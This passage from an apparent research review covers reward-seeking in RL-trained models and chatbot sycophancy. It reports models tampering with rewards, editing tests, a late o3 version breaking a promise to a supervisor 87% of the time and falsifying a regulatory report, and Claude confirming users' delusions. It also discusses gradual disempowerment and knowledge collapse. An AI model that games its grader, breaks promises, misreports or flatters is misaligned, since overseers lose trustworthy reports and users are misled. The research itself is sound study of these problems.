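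Other researchers have found models learning to exploit flaws without being told to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training games with different loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward and one that let it evaluate itself. Models often found and used these loopholes. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, such strategies can carry over to new tasks, and one model can pass them to another through training data.

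### Whether o3 followed its grader or its user

A model that cheats may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

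They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while users preferred double ones. For another copy, they said the opposite. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

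gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's taste over the user's. The method needs the parties' tastes to conflict because in early trials, the documents described only one party's taste and models inferred that the others shared it. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to serve the user.

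To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing copy leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this copy had not learned its role well, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. Even so, the error is a reason to trust the method more for measuring changes during training than for measuring how far a single model follows its grader.

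Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The average increase was clear, but it varied by task and was small or uncertain on some. The versions differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time in the first group and 9% in the second. The early version broke it 40% and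 24% of the time.

The late version broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the researchers had not taught it to break promises. It mostly stopped once it learned that the grader preferred honesty, even though the leadership in that case wanted the task done. Honesty that depends on a belief about the grader could disappear when that belief changes. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

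Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks that could easily be passed by editing the tests. Both models sided with the grader more than they had before that training. The average gap on one style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to edit them.

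The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the versions had not received the safety training that a company would normally add before release. In a small replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after similar training and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. For now it is reasonable to think that this kind of training can make a model follow its grader, but not that it always will.

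### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers train models on a growing range of tasks, partly to stop them from learning narrow tricks, but this variety might encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a company runs 1,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task gets as much practice as the general habit of working out what the grader checks. If the company spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific trick gets ten attempts, while the general habit can still get 1,000.

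An online essay, *Physics of RL*, presents a simplified mathematical model of this. In each attempt, the AI either reasons about its reward (reward-seeking) or does not. Training makes the better-scoring approach more common, and the AI becomes more skilled at the approach it uses more. Some of what it learns on one task carries over to others. As the number of tasks grows, reward-seeking can become the main approach even if it starts out very rare, but only if it gives better results on average at the start and carries over between tasks at least as well as the other approach.

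Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) extends the mathematics with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

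A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, is useful almost everywhere. Trying to do what the developers intend is too, and a model with that habit would also get its 1,000 attempts of practice. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over good intentions only on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend. If the argument is right, developers need accurate graders as well as varied tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour for similar reasons. A model might pursue a high score for each action rather than for the whole task.

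### Delusions as evidence about alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI treat chatbots that feed delusions as an early alignment failure. No developer set out to build one that does this. A chatbot will usually give sensible advice when asked in general terms how to respond to someone who is losing touch with reality. But in a long conversation with such a person, the same chatbot may tell them they have made a world-changing discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model can know what good behaviour is without acting on it, so making AI better informed will not by itself make it safe.

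These cases are good evidence against the view that understanding human values is enough, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do with more power. After two hours of grandiose talk, a model may simply produce more of it without pursuing any goal, including approval. That kind of fault might have little in common with the behavior of the agents that studied OpenAI's scorer and falsified records.

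### Does flattery belong with the rest?

Flattery and reward hacking can have the same origin in training, but a model may still learn something different in each case. A model can earn high scores without ever representing the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. A chatbot that praises every poem may not meet this definition, because it may only have learned a habit of praising poems. The habit may also have causes of its own, such as raters who share the user's mistake.

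In the o3 results the two even conflict, because later versions increasingly did what the grader wanted when the user wanted something else. A strongly reward-seeking chatbot would stop flattering people as soon as it learned that graders disliked flattery. A company could then report less sycophancy while the underlying fault was getting worse.

The same method could test how closely the two are related. Researchers could teach one copy of a chatbot that graders penalise flattery while users enjoy it, and teach another copy the reverse. If both copies flattered equally, flattery would look like a habit, but if only the second did, it would look like reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to programming style and honesty, so their results don't answer this question.

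Training away sycophancy could also make the reward-seeking behind it harder to find. If a reward-seeking model correctly guesses what its grader wants, it gets full marks, so training does not correct it. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, one model reached the right answer, siding with users, by reasoning that graders would reward it. They also cite earlier work in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

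Some evidence is more hopeful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Good behaviour can evidently spread as bad behaviour does. But a benchmark is also a grader, so we cannot tell from high scores alone whether a model is honest or has learned what such tests reward.

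The step from pleasing a grader to seeking power has the least evidence. Many employees pad their reports to satisfy a manager without planning to take over the company. A system that cuts corners for a good score might likewise prefer easy cheats to a risky and difficult takeover. Cotra notes that optimists doubt whether advanced models will have long-term goals at all. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes one way the step could still happen. A single copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps because it was given an unusually ambitious task, and then spread the goal to other copies through shared memory. This is a conjecture, and the o3 experiments could not have detected it, because they do not distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to hide another goal.

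Today's models also may not be a good guide to later ones. Much of this evidence comes from "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault they want to study. Biologists who study a disease in mice can compare the mice with human patients, but *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that alignment researchers have no such comparison, because the models they most want to understand do not exist yet. The o3 versions are more convincing than most model organisms because their reward-seeking arose in a company's actual training run.

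### What would follow for priorities

If the two problems share a cause, some research on flattery is also research on loss of control. Flattery is convenient to study because it is common, researchers can provoke it whenever they like, and a failed laboratory experiment does little harm. How much this research would help prevent loss of control depends on who is right in a disagreement that Cotra describes. Optimists expect many chances to practise on problems like flattery and then scale up the solutions. Pessimists expect little practice with deliberate deception, the hardest part, and perhaps only a couple of years between the first true Schemers and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future.

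The shared cause would not justify every project on sycophancy equally. Telling a chatbot in its hidden instructions not to flatter, or adding flattery to what a grader penalises, may help users straight away, but it does not reveal what is guiding the model's behaviour. Research on more accurate graders would help with both problems, as would tests of how models behave when the context suggests nobody is grading them. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could also repeat their measurement during training, where a sudden rise might be a sign that the grader had begun to reward something the developers did not intend. A funder who cares mainly about superintelligence would have good reason to pay for this work even if flattery did no harm.

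The argument largely does not apply to overreliance. Even a Saint's users could stop checking its answers and gradually lose the ability to check them, and more accurate grading might encourage this by making the answers better.

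## The view that deference is itself a path to losing control

Suppose a company's managers have an honest AI adviser that is nearly always right, and they come to follow its advice every time. If every company, ministry and court did the same, people would still formally be in charge, but few of them could tell whether the decisions were good or know how to change them. Some researchers think humanity could lose control this way, through a long series of reasonable choices to let AI handle something.

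### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a sudden event. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger from superintelligence lies in abrupt, large-scale events that cause an existential catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

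Kasirzadeh traces the accumulative route with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. An AI system damages one part of society, and the damage spreads to whatever depends on that part. Damage from different systems then combines, and each round leaves society less able to repair itself. Beyond some threshold, a modest shock can make the rest collapse. The accumulative case involves many ordinary systems that each affect only a few parts of society, unlike a superintelligence, which could reach almost every part by itself.

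Her main illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

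Deference plays only a small part in this scenario. Criminals and governments do much of the damage, and people suffer from having no source they can trust, which is a different problem from trusting a chatbot too much. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is therefore broader than the claim that people could hand over control willingly. It matters for setting priorities because, if it is right, harms that look merely social, including harm to people's judgement, could contribute to an existential catastrophe.

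One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the same connected world produced vaccines within a year and largely recovered.

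### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that could happen without a collapse. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The more important but less visible reason, they think, is that these institutions cannot work without people and so have to look after them reasonably well.

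In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has money to spend because someone pays for her work. If AI did most of the work, most people would no longer get their money from wages, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

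Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulates, a destructive idea could persist without human followers.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI profits to today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is some of the best historical evidence in the paper, because it concerns governments that did stop depending on their people's work. But the effect isn't automatic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

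People might foresee this and still not stop it, because a company that keeps humans checking every decision could lose business to one that does not. Countries face the same pressure. Some remedies could also backfire. If a government supported everyone who had lost their job to AI, people would depend on the state more than ever at a time when it no longer needed them.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while losing their say over what the economy, culture and government do. In absolute disempowerment, they might be unable to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, and say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing one.

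This argument does not depend on sycophancy or poor judgement. A factory owner may understand what is happening and automate anyway because her competitors have. More honest chatbots and better critical thinking would therefore not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Deference matters more in politics. If legislators ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, replacing them in an election may change very little.

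### From one user to a whole society

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) connects this large process to ordinary conversations with chatbots. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the newer paper extends that argument more than it provides independent support. Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

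In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She knows the forest matters and wants to protect it, but she is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her comment to the authorities. If the comment fails to express her position, she has been disempowered, even though she could still have written a better one herself.

Deference and the loss of skills count as disempowerment only when they lead to one of these results. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars still knows where he is and can go where he wants. Children defer to their parents, usually for good reason.

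Competition could turn individual deference into a loss of control for society. Sharma and colleagues expect that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with other people who use AI assistants. For example, a planning consultant who lets an AI write all her submissions might handle five times as many cases as a rival who thinks each one through. Clients will probably prefer her because she is faster and cheaper. If the AI's submissions consistently give less weight to forests than she would, then even though she signs each one, regional planning decisions will drift away from what people value.

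For this to happen, teams of people and AI would have to win the competition, and their work would have to depart from people's values in a consistent direction, because random departures would partly cancel out. Sharma and colleagues argue for the link but did not test either condition. Their data came from single conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and fewer than one in a thousand of these showed a severe potential for disempowerment.

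The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, a draft she later revised, focuses more on why people might not notice what they are giving up. She calls this the "boiling frog problem", after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats slowly. People ask a chatbot for help with an essay, then for medical advice, and eventually for company. Along the way they share private details and come to trust it as they would a friend, although they can't tell how it reaches its answers. Each step seems minor, but together they reduce people's ability to direct their own lives. Some chatbot makers also own social networks, and Schneider fears they will use the techniques that keep people scrolling to influence chatbot users.

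According to a footnote in the draft, a real frog would apparently jump out. People might too, and the argument needs evidence that they would not. Schneider's complaints about accuracy also concern models from 2024. But her point that a company can update a chatbot at any time still applies to better models, so evidence that a chatbot was reliable last month may not apply today. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, users had much less reason to trust the model than they had the week before.

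Schneider's argument ends with what she and Kyle Kilian call the "megasystem control problem". Chatbots from many companies increasingly interact online, and although each company can correct its own product, none controls the whole network. She compares testing one chatbot to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives this idea some support, since hundreds of agents coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But those agents all belonged to one company, which makes the case very different from a network that nobody controls. Deference would make such a network more dangerous because people would already depend on it when it went wrong.

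### How shared knowledge could collapse

People who consult AI instead of working things out may also stop adding to shared knowledge. Researchers use "knowledge collapse" for two versions of this worry. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) recounts that Peterson introduced the term for a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. The cause is a feedback loop between people and AI, of a kind Yang and colleagues also describe. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), the loop starts because language models tend to produce ideas from the middle of the range in their training data. An unusual farming method could disappear this way without anyone showing that it didn't work.

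*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) warns that people may produce too little new knowledge. The paper's mathematical model divides knowledge into general and specific. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases, which the whole profession shares, and specific knowledge of her patient. The model assumes that facts about the patient are useless to someone who knows nothing about diseases.

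When the doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. She benefits directly only from the first, so she decides how hard to work without considering the second. An AI agent that analyses the patient for her changes that decision. The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is higher when the likely error is smaller:

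precision about the patient = b + k × effort + a

Here b is what she would know anyway, k is how much she learns per unit of effort, and a is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Extra precision helps less when she already has a lot of it, so a more accurate AI makes her effort less worthwhile. She makes a better decision with less work, and if she chooses sensibly she cannot be worse off at first.

The profession's shared knowledge changes as follows:

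1 / next stock = 1 / (present stock + c × effort) + d

The number c is larger when more people pool what they learn, and d depends on how fast the world changes. In this model, knowledge decays because it goes out of date, as when new diseases appear. A "collapse" can therefore happen if doctors stop learning enough to keep up, even if they remember their training. As shared knowledge shrinks, effort becomes even less worthwhile, because facts about a patient are harder to use without that knowledge.

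Whether this spiral continues depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, the dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by about a third. If the shared stock is already small and then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half their previous effort, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth, and the stock shrinks further.

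| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI | Shared knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Settles at one level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high if it starts high enough, otherwise falls to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero from any starting point |

Crossing the accuracy threshold can cause a sudden drop, because the high level becomes unsustainable rather than declining smoothly to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, under fairly general conditions, people's long-run welfare can rise with the AI's accuracy up to a point, after which it falls. When effort is highly elastic and a very large community shares its knowledge, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, so a regulator aiming for it would have limited room for error.

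Acemoglu and colleagues consider a policy in which a regulator withholds the AI's advice until shared knowledge has recovered, then permanently limits the advice's accuracy by adding random errors. They also find that pooling human knowledge more effectively always raises welfare. Better pooling seems easier to defend to a patient than deliberately making their diagnosis less accurate.

The analysis by Acemoglu and colleagues is purely theoretical. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that it does not estimate how strongly effort responds to AI, although its prediction of collapse depends on this. An elasticity above 4 is a very sharp response, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that rules such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic. Collapse therefore seems less likely in medicine than in fields without such rules.

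Kallel and El Louadi cite research on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by roughly a quarter relative to comparable sites. The model predicts such a decline if programmers solve their problems privately and leave no answer for others to find. But some of the discussion may have moved to company wikis and private chats, where researchers cannot count it.

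The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. This year's mathematical proofs contradict that assumption, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. Acemoglu and colleagues examine a version in which AI adds knowledge at a fixed rate. The shared stock of knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But an AI that gives better advice would probably also make more discoveries, which a fixed rate doesn't account for.

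### Can people adapt or turn back?

All these arguments are weaker if people notice that they rely on AI too much and change their habits. People might also put the effort AI saves them into harder problems that add to shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi say that if this happened systematically, the mechanism behind the collapse would fail outright. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model by Acemoglu and colleagues consists of identical people in generations that never overlap. It leaves out people like a retired doctor who teaches students out of love for the subject, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's results about stability.

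Another simulation gives adaptation a larger role. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution. Copying saves effort, but in a changing world it need not leave a population better off, because copied answers go out of date and fewer people check them. Collins and colleagues found that access to an AI did not remove the paradox, but that it disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This is encouraging for subjects where failure is obvious, such as a program that crashes, but less so for advice about a marriage, where a person may never learn that the advice was bad.

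Even people who have noticed a problem may find it hard to reverse. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, withholding AI advice restores shared knowledge only if enough of it remains. To benefit future patients, doctors would also have to give up a tool that helps current ones, and Kallel and El Louadi consider the proposed limit on accuracy politically infeasible. Kulveit and colleagues add that people would be losing the votes, money and ability to strike that they would need to take power back. If that is right, reversal becomes harder the longer people wait, but it is still possible now, while governments and companies depend on human workers.

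The length of the causal chain is a more serious weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Continued progress has become easier to believe in over the past year, but little evidence has emerged on whether more capable AI would weaken institutions, or whether weaker institutions would lead to a permanent loss of influence.

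Kasirzadeh sees the complexity of the accumulative hypothesis as an advantage because it gives regulators a reason to watch how harms combine across different parts of society. But a theory with many routes to disaster can fit almost any evidence unless its supporters say in advance what would count against it. Kulveit and colleagues propose some useful measurements, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much elections still influence what governments do. If AI took over much of the work for a decade while workers' incomes and voters' influence held steady, that would be strong evidence against their central claim.

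Wide deference might also improve collective decisions. A town whose council and doctors follow accurate advice could be healthier and better run than one whose people insist on thinking everything through themselves. In the model that Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved collective learning in every environment, but replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic. By that reasoning, deferring to many specialised systems would be safer than having more than a billion people consult the same few general chatbots.

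Better decisions would not fully answer Kulveit and colleagues' concern, however. A town that follows excellent advice for thirty years may have nobody left who could run it differently, and its residents would discover this only when they wanted a change. Some people would accept that in exchange for good government, as others have accepted a capable monarch. But if the residents could no longer correct or stop the systems that ran their town, they would have lost control of them, however well the town was doing.

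## How much harm flattering chatbots do now

Nobody can yet measure a society's loss of control over its own affairs, but several research groups have measured how chatbots affect people today. In a March 2026 *Science* article, Cheng and colleagues counted how often chatbots side with their users and ran three experiments on how this affects people.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers tested 11 models on three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply, usually a popular answer from Reddit and occasionally one from a professional columnist. The second contained 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about actions that could harm the user or someone else, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They then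 measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Collection | Endorsement by humans | Average endorsement by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Posts the forum had judged wrong | 0%, because of how the researchers chose them | 51% |
| Potentially harmful actions | Not measured | 47% |

The preprint by Cheng and colleagues lists each model's results on the advice requests, and the models affirmed users about 87% of the time on average, compared with about 39% for humans. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of 48 or 49 percentage points. The article's phrase "49% more often than humans" understates this gap, because read literally it would mean about 58% against 39%.

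These percentages leave out most of the replies. GPT-4o classified the replies and was reliable only when they clearly approved or disapproved, so the researchers excluded the rest from their main results. That removed between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests and about two-thirds of the human ones. Counting every reply, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user 39% of the time and people did so 12% of the time, while two of the smaller models were roughly level with people. Most of the models do lean towards the user, but the 87% applies only to the minority of replies that take a clear position.

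The 51% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the models had to choose between two verdicts on each forum post, and a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The figure is good evidence that models often excuse behaviour that a crowd of strangers condemns. Determining whether they favour the poster would also require measuring how often they blame people whom the forum cleared.

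For harmful actions, the differences between models are more informative than the average. When the models took a clear position, DeepSeek's endorsed the action 71% of the time and GPT-4o 67%, compared with 29% for Anthropic's Claude and 25% for Google's Gemini. A chatbot can evidently be useful enough to sell without endorsing most of the harmful actions its users propose.

### What one conversation does to a quarrel

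In two of the experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to his family at Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law miscarried, and she cries for the rest of the day. In all four cases, the Reddit forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants read a reply that sided either with them or with the other person in the dispute, then wrote that person a message. They also rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

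In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the others to a version instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table shows how people who got flattering replies differed from those who got critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

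| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with replies presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In the messages, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. A warm tone made no difference to how people judged the dispute. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. One possible reason for the effect of flattery is that the flattering chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies in the live chats.

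The live chat was closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effect. Even that effect may overstate what flattery does, because the comparison chatbot condemned the user. The condemnation alone could explain the difference between the two groups. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also unclear how many people in the live chats were wrong to feel justified, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad judgement, since a crowd had already blamed the poster, but the participants had nothing at stake. All three experiments measured what people said straight after reading or chatting, so nobody knows whether those in the live chats went on to apologise. All the participants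 were in the United States.

The flattery was realistic for its time. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed the users about as often as the chatbot told to flatter them.

Sycophancy can also affect people's confidence in beliefs unrelated to their own conduct. Rathje and colleagues found this for political views, and Batista and Griffiths found it for guesses in a number puzzle. Participants who did the puzzle with the default chatbot became slightly more confident on average, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 23 points out of 100, and many participants probably became less confident.

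### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, mostly unwise things they were considering, such as neglecting sleep. All the chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. To make the neutral one, the researchers had to put each reply through a model a second time to remove approving language.

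At the end of the study, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may have made those people seem less satisfying. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They were more inclined than the neutral group to act on their chatbot's advice, which tended to be more self-centred.

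Several other harms did not appear. People who used the flattering chatbot spent as much time with other people, and felt as well understood by them, as the neutral group did. They also showed as much intellectual humility, were no more certain of their own views, and did not differ in emotional well-being.

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This seems to conflict with the *Science* results. The simplest explanation is that much of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The two teams also asked different questions, and a person can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more.

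If so, the main harm to people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel may be that they miss criticism they needed to hear. How much they lose depends on whom they would otherwise have asked. Someone who would have asked a candid sister loses more than someone who would have asked nobody.

Social satisfaction fell by about a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers had classed in advance as exploratory. They argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and the effects were not confined to people with few friends or those who already trusted AI. But they can't tell whether the effects would grow, level off or fade after three weeks. The fall in satisfaction would be a substantial social harm if it lasted for years, but would hardly matter if it disappeared when the novelty wore off.

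### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contain

Experiments cannot show how often things go badly wrong in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for "disempowerment potential", the potential to disempower users through their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

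| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

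Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

In some severe cases of reality distortion, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude could distort someone's view of reality, and outright invention was rare.

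The other two kinds depend less on flattery. Claude might, for example, call a user's partner "toxic" or write a complete message for the user to send to a romantic interest. An adviser who never flattered anyone could do both. Anthropic therefore says that reducing sycophancy is necessary but will not be enough.

The danger was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use a chatbot for.

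Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and actual harm with the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves.

The researchers also looked for signs that a conversation had affected someone. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some sent a message Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people may never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. But nobody checked with the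 users, and an AI model reading a transcript can mistake a joke or a story for a sincere belief.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to this harm. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but those who had apparently adopted false beliefs still tended to rate their conversations favorably.

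Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The data for this trend come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, so a change in who gives ratings could explain part of it. For instance, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, people have less reason to rate technical conversations, and personal ones make up more of the sample. That cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, the rise may be due more to people confiding in Claude more readily than to Claude flattering them more.

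### From a rate to a daily count

Even a low rate can mean many cases. Sharma and colleagues consider a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion

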